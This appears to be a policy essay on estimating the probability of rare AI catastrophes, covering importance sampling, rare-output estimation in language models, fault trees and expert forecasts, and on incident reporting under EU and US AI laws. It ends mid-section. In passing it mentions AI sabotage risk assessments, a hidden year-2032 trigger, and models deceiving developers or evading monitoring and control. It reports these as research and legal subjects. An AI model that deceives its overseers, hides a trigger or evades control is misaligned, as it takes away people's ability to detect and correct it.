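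Past models are another possible source of evidence. A developer that has released ten models without a catastrophe might use Laplace's rule to claim 92% confidence that the eleventh will meet the safety goal. But this assumes that all ten met the goal, and a dangerous model could easily spend a year in use without causing a catastrophe. The eleventh model will probably also be more capable than the other ten, so their record may not apply to it.

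The car company has a similar difficulty. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* suggests starting from the share of similar systems that proved sound after long use. By Laplace's rule, 90% confidence that the next system is sound would take eight sound systems out of eight. But showing directly that even one earlier car was 100 times safer than human drivers would take about 27 billion miles without a death.

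A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It is the obvious place to set out reasons for a prior. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) breaks the top claim into smaller ones until evidence can support or refute each directly. It also lists "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim, and the case has to address every one of them. Examples include tests that covered too few situations and an analysis that missed a hazard.

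This makes an argument easier to criticise, but it doesn't produce a value for θ. Bloomfield and colleagues call calculating overall confidence "very much a research topic". In many situations, they expect assessors to deal with doubts one by one until none seems significant, and then to describe their confidence in words such as "adequate".

AI developers have begun to publish arguments of this kind. In 2025 Anthropic assessed whether its model Claude Opus 4 might contribute to a catastrophe by acting on harmful goals of its own. Anthropic judged the risk very low but not negligible, partly because it was moderately confident that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and could not carry out complex sabotage undetected. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the assessment and broadly agreed with its conclusion but disputed parts of the reasoning.

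The claim that a model is not capable enough to cause a particular catastrophe is probably the best available basis for a strong prior. Testers can check it by having the model attempt the necessary steps, provided they try hard enough to get its best performance. But they have to test the claim again for each more capable model, and eventually it may be false. If it is, the developer has to rely on evidence about the model's goals and safeguards, which is harder to turn into a probability.

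### How much the prior decides

Defenders of the Bayesian approach argue that developers always know more about a system than its mileage. A car company has simulations, design reviews and brake tests, and ignoring them would waste evidence. Defenders can add that leaving out the prior doesn't make an analysis neutral. In the car example, someone who gives the car an even chance of meeting its goal needs 273 million miles, almost exactly as many as the calculation without a prior requires. People who treat its 95% as a degree of belief are therefore reasoning much as if they had started from even odds. Conservative Bayesian inference at least makes the assumption explicit, so others can challenge it.

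Critics reply that the conclusion depends mostly on the prior. An assessor who starts with 95% confidence needs no road testing at all. For one who starts with 90%, the 69 million miles only cut the doubt from 10% to 5%, and a car as deadly as a human driver would have a 47% chance of completing them without a death. A company that wants to launch its car also has an incentive to choose a high θ.

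Some engineers object to using probabilities for design faults at all. Littlewood and Strigini reported in 2011 that practitioners they respected considered it a waste of resources and "a dangerous temptation for self-delusion", and wanted better engineering practices instead. Littlewood and Strigini answered that choosing between two sets of practices means arguing about which makes accidents rarer, which is already an argument about probability. If the calculation shows little reason for confidence in a system before its release, they regard that as a benefit of the method.

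The defenders have the better case when someone can check the prior, as the hospital can. For an AI catastrophe, the critics' objection is much harder to answer. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the yearly probability of catastrophe is at most 1 in 10,000, and wants to be 95% confident that it is below 1%. That prior reduces the number of years without a catastrophe the assessor needs from 299 to about 75. The four years since ChatGPT's release raise the assessor's confidence from 90% to 90.4%.

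An assessor who starts with 10% confidence that the risk is below 1% reaches only 10.4% after four clean years. Both figures are minimums, because the method assumes the worst about everything the assessor leaves unstated, so they don't imply that the risk is probably above 1%. To finish at 95%, the assessor would have to start at 94.8%.

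## Estimating rare failures without waiting for them

An assessor who has to start out 94.8% confident needs a reason for that confidence other than the four-year record. One option is to calculate the risk with a model instead of estimating it from observed catastrophes, but every such method relies on an assumption in place of the missing data.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Assumption in place of the data |
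|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | Tests in which the failure is unusually common | Probability of a failure the tester has defined | The tests cover all the main ways the failure can happen |
| Modelling internal activity | Recordings of an AI model's internal activity on ordinary inputs | Probability of a defined output | The activity follows a fitted curve, or its parts vary independently |
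| Extrapolation | Measured risk of a few hundred queries | Risk of the worst query among many more | The trend continues, and future queries resemble the tested ones |
| Fault trees | Failure rates of components, and a diagram of how they combine | Probability of an accident | The diagram is complete and treats shared causes correctly |
| Expert forecasts | Judgement | Probability of almost anything | The forecasters' skill extends to this question |

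### Importance sampling

Random testing is a slow way to estimate the probability of a rare failure, because nearly every test goes well. Importance sampling makes the failure more common in the tests, then corrects the estimate for that increase.

Suppose that one request in 10,000 to a medical chatbot concerns a certain pair of drugs. The chatbot gives dangerous advice in 2% of these requests and never otherwise, so its overall failure rate is 2 in a million. A tester who picked requests at random would need about 500,000 to expect a single failure. Instead, the tester uses 1,000 requests, half of them about the two drugs, and finds 10 failures. Such requests are 5,000 times as common in the test as in real use, so each failure counts as only 1/5,000 of a failure:

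10 × (1/5,000) ÷ 1,000 = 2 in a million.

Each failure gets a weight of p/q, where p is the probability of that case in real use and q is its probability in the test. The estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of cases tested. It is right on average as long as the test could produce every kind of failure that can occur in real use.

A single estimate can still be badly wrong. Suppose the chatbot also gives dangerous advice in response to one in 100,000 of all other requests, which raises the true rate to about 12 in a million. There is a 99.5% chance that the 500 other requests in the test produce no such failure, in which case the estimate stays near 2 in a million, a sixth of the true rate. In the remaining 0.5% of tests, one failure with a weight of about 2 raises the estimate to roughly 2,000 in a million. The average over many tests is correct, but almost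 every individual test gives a figure that is too low, and the tester can't tell this from the results.

### Rare outputs of language models

In *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, describes its programme to estimate how often an AI model would do something catastrophic, even when nobody can find an input that makes it do so. Wu and Hilton (2024) reported the first experiments in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They gave small language models random text and estimated how often a particular token (a word or part of a word) would be the model's top choice for the next token. They tested tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion.

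Each method could run a model about 65,000 times, too few for random sampling to find anything. To check the estimates, the researchers ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. A token with a probability of 1 in a billion would still appear only about four times, so the reference values for the rarest tokens are rough.

A study compared importance sampling with methods that can estimate the probability of a rare output, here a single target token, without any examples of it. One of these methods records the model's internal activity on n ordinary inputs, splits each recording into two parts, and pairs every first part with every second part. This produces n² artificial recordings, or 4.3 billion from 65,000 runs. The estimate is the share of these recordings that would lead to the target token, and it is valid only if the two parts vary independently. Both approaches were more accurate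 than random sampling, and importance sampling was the most accurate.

Wu and Hilton still want better methods for looking inside the model, because searching for failures may be hopeless. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gave the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Ordinary test inputs would not reveal the problem.

Assuming independence can produce probability estimates that are far too low. In an illustration from the Alignment Research Center, an action is catastrophic only if 20 internal features are all active at once, and each is active on one input in 100. Multiplying these probabilities as if the features were independent gives (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. But if one input in a billion activates all 20 together, the true probability is at least 10⁻⁹, which is 10³¹ times higher. The group's approach also needs a "catastrophe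 detector", a program that recognises catastrophic actions, and the group says it does not yet know how to build one with the properties it needs.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, pointed out a weakness in Wu and Hilton's earlier comparison. Many estimates were exactly zero, which the scoring formula could not handle, so Wu and Hilton adjusted all the estimates using the known true probabilities, which nobody has in real use. Parulekar and Liu propose a score that accepts zeros and a method that approaches the rare output in stages. If one in ten internal states passes the first stage, one in ten of those passes the second, and so on, nine stages reach a probability of 1 in a billion. The method relies on a fitted curve for how the internal states vary.

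The best method depended on how overestimates and underestimates were weighted. When they counted about equally, the staged method did better than the pairing method in two of three small models and roughly tied in the third. When underestimates counted much more, the pairing method could do better because it tends to overestimate. A regulator might reasonably prefer that bias, but should then not treat the result as a best estimate.

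*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extensive checks, covering 319 kinds of rare event in two models, the larger with about 2.6 billion parameters. Here the input is fixed, and the rarity comes from the model's random choices as it writes. The researchers adjust a copy of the model until the event is common, sample texts from the copy, and weight each text by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. Most of the events were harmless, such as a particular word appearing within the next 50 tokens of a story.

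Measuring a 1-in-a-billion event to within 10% by random sampling would take about 100 billion texts. Yang and colleagues used a shortcut to calculate reference values for single words. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token at each step, so they could take the probability that the target word would first appear at that step and add these up over the text. Every text then contributes to the reference value, even if the word never appears in it. For the rarest words, the reference values had standard errors of about 1%.

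For words with a probability between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, about 1,100 samples were enough to get within a factor of ten of the true value 95% of the time. Random sampling would have needed about 92 million. Even including the time spent adjusting the copy, the method used about 950 times less computing time. It did much worse on texts that had to contain three given words in any order. It used 11 times less computing time than random sampling for the rarest of five such combinations, but more for the other four.

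The main risk, as in the chatbot example, is that the copy may rarely produce some kinds of text that contain the target. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the weights they observe "cannot certify coverage of unobserved event paths". They also did not test any realistic failures, for which the shortcut would not be available.

Researchers have checked estimates of harmful behaviour only at much higher probabilities. According to Yang and colleagues, Angell and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to harmful outputs with probabilities around 1 in 10,000 and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than random testing. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, extrapolated from a related model in which harmful answers are common. They checked their results against 100,000 answers per prompt, so they could not verify rates much below 1 in 100,000.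 Their method identified the prompts that ever produced a harmful answer as well as random sampling did, with up to 30 times fewer samples.

### The worst of many queries

A developer may test a model on a thousand queries and then release it to answer billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the worst behaviour in the larger set from the smaller one. They first estimate the probability that the model gives a harmful answer to each test query. Even if no harmful answer appears in testing, these estimates can distinguish a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in a billion. They then fit a curve to the estimates for the ten riskiest queries and extend it to the number of queries expected after release.

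Extreme value theory suggests that the logarithm of the riskiest query's failure probability shrinks by the same factor every time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a 10⁻⁸ chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent has halved, so the forecast is 10⁻² for the riskiest in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for the riskiest in 100,000. A model that seemed safe in the test would then fail one time in ten on the riskiest of 100,000 queries.

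The researchers tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

| Result | Jones and colleagues' method | Simpler method (log-normal curve fitted to all queries) |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 (a factor of 50) | 2.4 (a factor of 250) |
| Forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

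The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some forecasts were very far off. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% were wrong by an average factor of at least 3,000. Forecasts that were too low would have falsely reassured a developer.

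The method assumes that future queries come from the same source as the test queries. Jones and colleagues met this assumption by generating both in the same way, but real attackers change their approach when one fails. Pernice and Aranguri also suggest that the trend may depend more on how risk varies among the prompts in a dataset than on the model. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) supports this suggestion, tracing a similar pattern in repeated attempts at a set of tasks to a heavy-tailed spread of success probabilities across the tasks. If the trend does depend mainly on the dataset, a developer needs a new curve for each new kind of query. Nobody appears to have published an independent test of the forecasts against a real release.

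### Fault trees and their record

A harmful answer leads to catastrophe only if someone acts on it, succeeds, and gets past every safeguard. Engineers combine steps like these in a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the failures that could cause it. They multiply the probabilities when several parts must all fail, and roughly add them when any one failure is enough.

Suppose a chemical plant loses its cooling if both pumps fail or if the power fails. Each pump has a 1 in 1,000 probability of failing, and the power has a 1 in 10,000 probability. If the pumps fail independently, they contribute 1 in a million, so the total is about 1 in 10,000. But if 5% of pump failures have a cause that disables both pumps, the pumps contribute about 50 in a million. Probabilistic risk assessment combines fault trees with diagrams of what could happen after an initial failure to estimate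 how often accidents of each severity will occur.

The record of such estimates is mixed. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the Space Shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. He reported that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while its managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expect to lose only one.

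The 24 flights before *Challenger* had all returned safely, but that record was compatible with any risk up to about 12% per flight, so it could not settle the dispute. Managers had also read too much into it. Seals of the same type as those that failed on *Challenger* had been damaged on earlier flights, and Feynman criticised NASA for treating those flights' safe return as proof that the damage was acceptable.

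NASA flew 135 missions and lost two shuttles, about one loss per 68 missions. If the managers' estimate had been right, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million. The engineers' estimate was close to the observed rate, although in 2011 NASA analysts put the risk of the earliest flights at roughly 1 in 10.

The Reactor Safety Study, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen and published in 1975, was the first full assessment for nuclear power. It put the chance of a reactor core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. Power reactors worldwide have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so at that rate we would expect one such accident. There have been three major ones, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima.

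If the study's rate were right everywhere, three or more accidents would happen about 8% of the time. Three reactors melted at Fukushima, so counting reactors instead of accidents gives five, and the probability of five or more is only 0.4%. But that calculation wrongly treats the three meltdowns as independent, when a single tsunami knocked out cooling at all three reactors. The study also covered only American designs, and the United States has had one major accident in nearly 5,000 reactor-years, which had about a 22% chance at the study's rate. The estimate was probably too low for the world as a whole, but 20,000 reactor-years of data aren't enough to prove it.

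A 1978 review for the NRC could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but concluded that the study had greatly understated their margin of error. The study was more useful for identifying sources of risk. It identified small leaks and operator errors as important causes of core damage, and both contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

AI has no comparable stock of component failure rates. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, propose to divide expected loss into three factors:

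expected loss = probability of a failure × probability that the failure causes harm × average harm.

Separating the factors is useful because a company can reduce the chance that a failure causes harm, for example by requiring human approval, without improving the model. But the paper has no data to estimate the factors. Its main illustration is the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software update. Srivastava and Sah assume a 90% chance that a failure causes harm and a maximum loss of $500 million, then calculate that the update had a 98% chance of failing. The calculation treats the loss from this one update as the average loss per update. If only one such update in 1,000 went wrong, the average loss would be about $440,000, and the same formula would give a failure probability of about 0.1%.

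Errors also accumulate when an analyst multiplies the probabilities of successive steps. Suppose an analyst divides the path to an AI-assisted pandemic into four steps and knows the probability of each to within a factor of ten. If the errors are independent, the product is known only to within a factor of about 100. If they all run in the same direction, the product could be too high or too low by a factor of 10,000.

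### The chance that the argument is wrong

A calculation may produce a tiny probability and still contain a mistake. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg showed how much this matters. They were responding to arguments that a new particle collider was extremely unlikely to destroy the Earth. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

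P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

The argument itself supplies only P(X given A). Suppose a developer's safety analysis puts the yearly probability of catastrophe at 1 in a billion. A reviewer thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw in the analysis, and would put the risk at 1 in 100 if there were one. The total is

0.999 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 10⁻⁵,

or 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the developer's figure. Refining the analysis until it gave 1 in a trillion would leave the total almost unchanged. The developer would do better to make a flaw less likely, or to add a second argument that does not share the weaknesses of the first. If two such arguments each had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the contribution from both being wrong would fall to 1 in 100 million.

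A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 is not especially pessimistic. In 1954, American physicists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to release the energy of about 6 million tons of TNT. It released the energy of 15 million tons because they had wrongly assumed that one form of the lithium in the bomb would hardly react.

The possibility of a mistake doesn't make every catastrophe plausible, because the size of the floor depends on what the risk would be if the argument failed. If the reviewer had other reasons to put that risk at 1 in 100 million, the possible flaw would add only 1 in 100 billion, and the developer's figure would stand.

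Allowing for the chance that an argument is flawed lowers very high risk estimates. Suppose someone argues that AI has a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe this century. If there is a 30% chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk would then be 1%, the total risk is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 1%, or about 63%.

### Forecasts by experts

When no calculation is convincing, people often turn to expert judgement. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events, tried to persuade each other about extinction risks. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%.

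In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base decisions on these probabilities. Forecasters can justify a probability by counting similar past events or by deriving it from a reliable theory. Narayanan and Kapoor see no past event similar enough to extinction by AI. Theory works for asteroids, because physics and thousands of small impacts make it possible to estimate how often large ones occur, but nobody has such a theory of how technology and governments will develop. They describe estimates that have neither basis as "feelings dressed up as numbers".

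Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record on elections is no evidence of skill at predicting extinction, and that ordinary scoring hardly penalises people who exaggerate rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that this forecaster is worse under a common scoring rule.

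That figure is so large because only 1% of the events in their example are rare enough to expose the difference. An evaluator who looked only at rare events would detect the difference much sooner. If a forecaster gives 300 independent events a 1% chance each and none happens, that result suggests, by the rule of three, that the forecasts are too high. But their objection about dissimilar events still holds, because a forecaster who passed this test on bankruptcies and storms might still be wrong about AI.

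Later results from the tournament support that objection, but they don't show which group was right about extinction. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts had given it 8.6%. AI did reach that standard by then. The institute found no relation between forecasters' accuracy on such short-term questions and their estimates of the long-term risk.

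Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside possible reasons that the estimates are too low because they argue that the burden of proof lies with those who want governments to restrict AI. This view about who should have to justify a policy is not evidence that the risk is small, and regulators of aircraft and reactors put the burden on the company instead.

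In the strongest reply to AI as Normal Technology, a reader comments below the essay that if the probabilities are too unreliable to justify restricting AI, they are also too unreliable to support the essay's confident claim that restrictions are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. The essay favors policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asks whether policies should also help if the risk is high.

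The absence of similar events gives no reason to choose a probability of 0.01% over 10%, or the reverse. Concluding that the risk is tiny because there is no evidence for it is therefore the same mistake as concluding that it is large because nobody can rule it out.

Rough estimates can still guide a decision if every plausible value leads to the same choice. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and a safety measure would halve its yearly probability. If the measure costs $100 million a year, it pays for itself when the probability without it is above 0.02%. If it costs $10 billion a year, the threshold is 2%. A government that is sure the probability is between 0.1% and 1% should therefore adopt the measure at the cheaper price and reject it at the higher one. If the government can only narrow the probability to between 0.001% and 10%, it can't tell from this calculation whether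 the measure is worth buying at either price.

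## Incident-rate targets in AI law

A government that can't estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe might still set a legal limit on it and leave developers to work out how to comply. Lawyers call this kind of rule a performance standard. An incident-rate target is a performance standard that sets a maximum number of incidents per unit of exposure or time, such as one serious crash per 5 million miles.

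The main AI laws in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom do not set a maximum acceptable rate of catastrophes. They require companies to report incidents, publish safety plans and, in one US state, hire auditors.

### What the law does with incidents now

The EU's AI Act contains two duties to report "serious incidents". The term covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. One duty applies to companies that supply "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications, which must report to national authorities. The European Commission's *Article 73* gives them 15 days from learning of an incident, ten if someone has died, and two if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure. They must then investigate, assess the risk and take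 corrective action. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) describes draft guidance on which events count as serious incidents under this article, and on how the article interacts with reporting duties in other EU laws.

Companies do not have to file these reports yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes amendments, in force since July, that postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. According to Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, incident reporting will now start in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

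The other duty, in Article 55, has applied since August 2025 to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. Many of these developers have also signed a voluntary code of practice, promising to estimate the probability and severity of harm. The code lets them express the estimate in words.

Neither article sets a maximum number of incidents. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists the aims of Article 73 as detecting risks early, holding companies accountable, acting quickly and building public trust. An authority can do all of this one incident at a time, without calculating a rate.

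In the United States, three states have passed laws on the most advanced AI models. California's SB 53 came first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

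The figures of 50 people and $1 billion set a minimum size for the harm but no limit on how often it may happen. A "material" risk could be 1% a year or one in a million. The words "single incident" also exclude harm spread thinly across many people.

New York's law and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives the New York law's effective date as 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 and that it takes effect on the same day as New York's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing one template.

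| Law | Applies from | Deadline for reporting an incident |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | August 2025 | Without undue delay |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | December 2027 or August 2028 | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | 72 hours |

The states' reports will not be enough to calculate an incident rate. A report to California's Office of Emergency Services must include the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. It doesn't have to include how much people were using the model. The reports are exempt from public records laws, and the state will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027. New York plans to do the same from 2028 and Illinois from 2029.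 Mengesha and colleagues point out that in Europe the reports under the two articles go to different bodies, and nobody has a mandate to combine or publish them.

The penalties do not depend on the number of catastrophes either. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The violations are failing to publish or send a required document, making a false statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow the developer's own safety framework. A developer that met all of these requirements could contribute to a catastrophe without violating the Act, although its victims could still sue under other laws.

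According to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*, an earlier version of the New York bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that they determined would create an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Developers would have had to judge the probability of harm themselves, and the bill set no numerical threshold. The amended text dropped the ban.

The law comes closest to setting an outcome target in its rules on automated vehicles. The US road safety regulator has required crash reports since 2021, but it sets no maximum crash rate and doesn't collect the mileage needed to calculate crash rates. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles aimed at making these vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and making roads safer than they would be without them.

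The British test sets an outcome but not yet an incident-rate target. The available crash rates, like Waymo's benchmark, are averages that include drunk and distracted drivers, and nobody can calculate a separate rate for careful and competent ones. To enforce the test by counting crashes, ministers would have to choose a maximum rate, such as half the average. Otherwise, an assessor must compare the vehicle's behaviour in particular situations with what a careful driver would have done, as courts already do in dangerous driving cases.

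### Proposals for a numerical limit

*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, 2024) examines whether AI regulation should copy the numerical limits used for aircraft and reactors. It distinguishes risk thresholds from capability thresholds. A risk threshold limits the probability of a given harm, such as no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of contributing to 1,000 deaths. A capability threshold is something a model can do that triggers extra safeguards, such as guiding a novice through making a known pathogen. A tester can check a capability threshold by giving the model the task, but checking a risk threshold also requires estimates of how many people would try, how many would succeed and how many would die.

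Koessler and her co-authors see advantages in risk thresholds. Developers would have to say how much risk they accept before they know whether a profitable model exceeds it, and could compare very different dangers on one scale. But they consider current estimates of AI risk too unreliable to decide directly whether a company may release a model. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those to make decisions. They think risk thresholds should influence decisions more directly if the estimates improve, and that governments are ultimately better placed than companies to set them.

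This is sensible advice, but to choose a capability threshold that keeps the risk below 1 in 10,000, someone must still estimate how much each capability adds to the risk. That estimate is still uncertain, but it is made earlier, so a company can't lower it at the last minute to get a particular model released.

Aircraft and nuclear regulators treat their target accident rates as design goals and check them mainly by analysis. An AI law could adopt a similar goal now, but a regulator would have difficulty enforcing it by counting catastrophes.

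### Enforcing a ceiling

Suppose a law allows each developer an average of one catastrophe in ten years, and a regulator reviews each developer's record every two years. One developer's systems are five times over the limit, causing a catastrophe every two years on average. If catastrophes arrive at random, the chance of a clean record at the review is

e^(−0.5 × 2) = e⁻¹ ≈ 37%.

| True rate, compared with the limit | Chance of 2 clean years | Chance of 10 clean years | Chance of 30 clean years |
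|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 98% | 90% | 74% |
| Half | 90% | 61% | 22% |
| At the limit | 82% | 37% | 5% |
| Twice | 67% | 14% | 0.2% |
| Five times | 37% | 0.7% | Almost zero |

By the rule of three, a developer would need about 30 years without an incident to show with 95% confidence that its incident rate is within the limit. A developer whose true rate is half the limit would usually have at least one incident in that time, and so fail to show this.

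No legislature would accept one catastrophe per developer every ten years, and a stricter limit is even harder to enforce. If the limit were one catastrophe every 10,000 years, a developer whose true rate was 100 times higher would still have a 98% chance of getting through a two-year review without one. Proving compliance would take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe.

A regulator could try to shorten the wait by pooling developers' records. Fifteen developers with two incident-free years each have 30 developer-years between them, enough to show that their average rate is within the limit of one incident in ten years, if their failures are independent. But one developer could still be far above the limit. If one of the fifteen had ten times the permitted rate and the others had no risk of an incident, the group would still have a 14% chance of going two years without one.

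### Who has to prove what

Two years without a catastrophe do not show whether a developer is within the limit of one catastrophe in ten years. One catastrophe in those two years would not show this either, because a developer exactly at the limit has an 18% chance of at least one. The result of the review therefore depends on what the law presumes when the data are inconclusive.

If the regulator must prove a breach with 95% confidence, it needs to observe at least two catastrophes in the two years, because a developer whose rate is exactly at the limit would have two or more only 1.8% of the time. If the developer must instead prove compliance, even two years without a catastrophe are not enough. A law could also treat any catastrophe as a breach, whatever the underlying rate.

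| Rule at the two-year review | Developer at a tenth of the limit | Developer five times over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator must prove a breach | Penalised 0.02% of the time | Penalised 26% of the time |
| Any catastrophe is a breach | Penalised 2% of the time | Penalised 63% of the time |
| Developer must prove compliance from its record | Always fails | Always fails |

The first rule lets most dangerous developers continue, and the third stops safe developers as well as dangerous ones. The second does better, but it lets the regulator act only after a catastrophe.

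Existing laws assign the burden of proof differently. A drug company has to show that its product is safe and effective before selling it, while the New York attorney general would have to prove a violation in court to collect a penalty from an AI developer. Statistics alone can't determine who should bear the burden, because someone has to decide which mistake would be worse.

A hypothetical AI system brings benefits worth $20 billion a year. It is either safe and causes no catastrophes, or dangerous and causes one every two years on average, each costing $100 billion, for an average loss of $50 billion a year. Banning it is better if the probability that it is dangerous is above 20/50, or 40%, so a regulator who puts that probability at 50% should ban it. Two years of operation without a catastrophe would lower the probability to about 27%, and the regulator should then allow it. But a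 banned system can't build up a clean record, so the regulator might never learn that the ban was a mistake.

In this example, requiring 95% confidence from either side would be wrong. If the damage were ten times larger, the system would have to be banned whenever the probability that it was unsafe exceeded 4%, so the developer would need to show close to 95% confidence that it was safe. The case for putting the burden of proof on developers therefore gets stronger as the possible harm grows. But a law that does so amounts to a ban unless it accepts evidence beyond a clean record, such as capability tests and a safety case.

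### When a count carries a penalty

A company that pays a penalty for each recorded incident can reduce what it pays by having fewer incidents or by recording fewer. The second response is common with workplace injuries. *Organizational Injury Rate Underreporting* (Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti, 2008) compared medical records from 38 construction contractors with the injury logs they kept for the US government. Firms whose workers rated the safety climate as good had left 47% of eligible injuries out of their logs, while firms with a poor safety climate had left out 81%. A regulator who relied on the logs would therefore have underestimated injuries most at the firms with a poor safety climate.

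In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office surveyed doctors and nurses who treat injured workers. More than a third said that company officials or workers had asked them to provide less treatment than an injury needed so that the injury would not have to be recorded. An incentive to keep recorded injuries low can therefore make injuries worse.

Aviation regulators dealt with this problem by protecting people who report mistakes. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to send confidential reports of mistakes to NASA, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. Denmark passed a law in 2001 that protected air traffic controllers who reported their errors, and reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Almost all of the increase must have come from events that controllers would previously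 have kept to themselves, because flying had not become 60 times more dangerous.

The state AI laws penalise a failure to report but not the incident itself, which is the right way round if the aim is to learn about incidents. Adding a penalty for each incident would change the incentive. Suppose that a company would have to pay F for a reported incident, that an investigator has a 20% chance of uncovering a hidden one, and that the company would then pay F plus New York's $1 million for a first failure to report. Hiding the incident is cheaper if

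F > 0.2 × (F + $1 million),

or whenever F is above $250,000. A legislature that wanted a penalty of $100 million for each incident would have to raise the penalty for concealment to $400 million, or make concealment much easier to discover.

A company may not need to lie to report fewer incidents, because the laws leave a lot to its judgement. California's 15 days start when the developer "discovers" the incident, which gives it some reason not to look very hard. New York's 72 hours can also start when the developer knows enough to form a "reasonable belief" that an incident has happened, so ignorance is a weaker excuse there. Under all three state laws, a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring counts as a critical safety incident only if this "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Engineers might reasonably disagree about whether a particular case qualifies,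 and if each qualifying case cost the company $100 million, its lawyers would probably make the decision.

### Where outcome targets work

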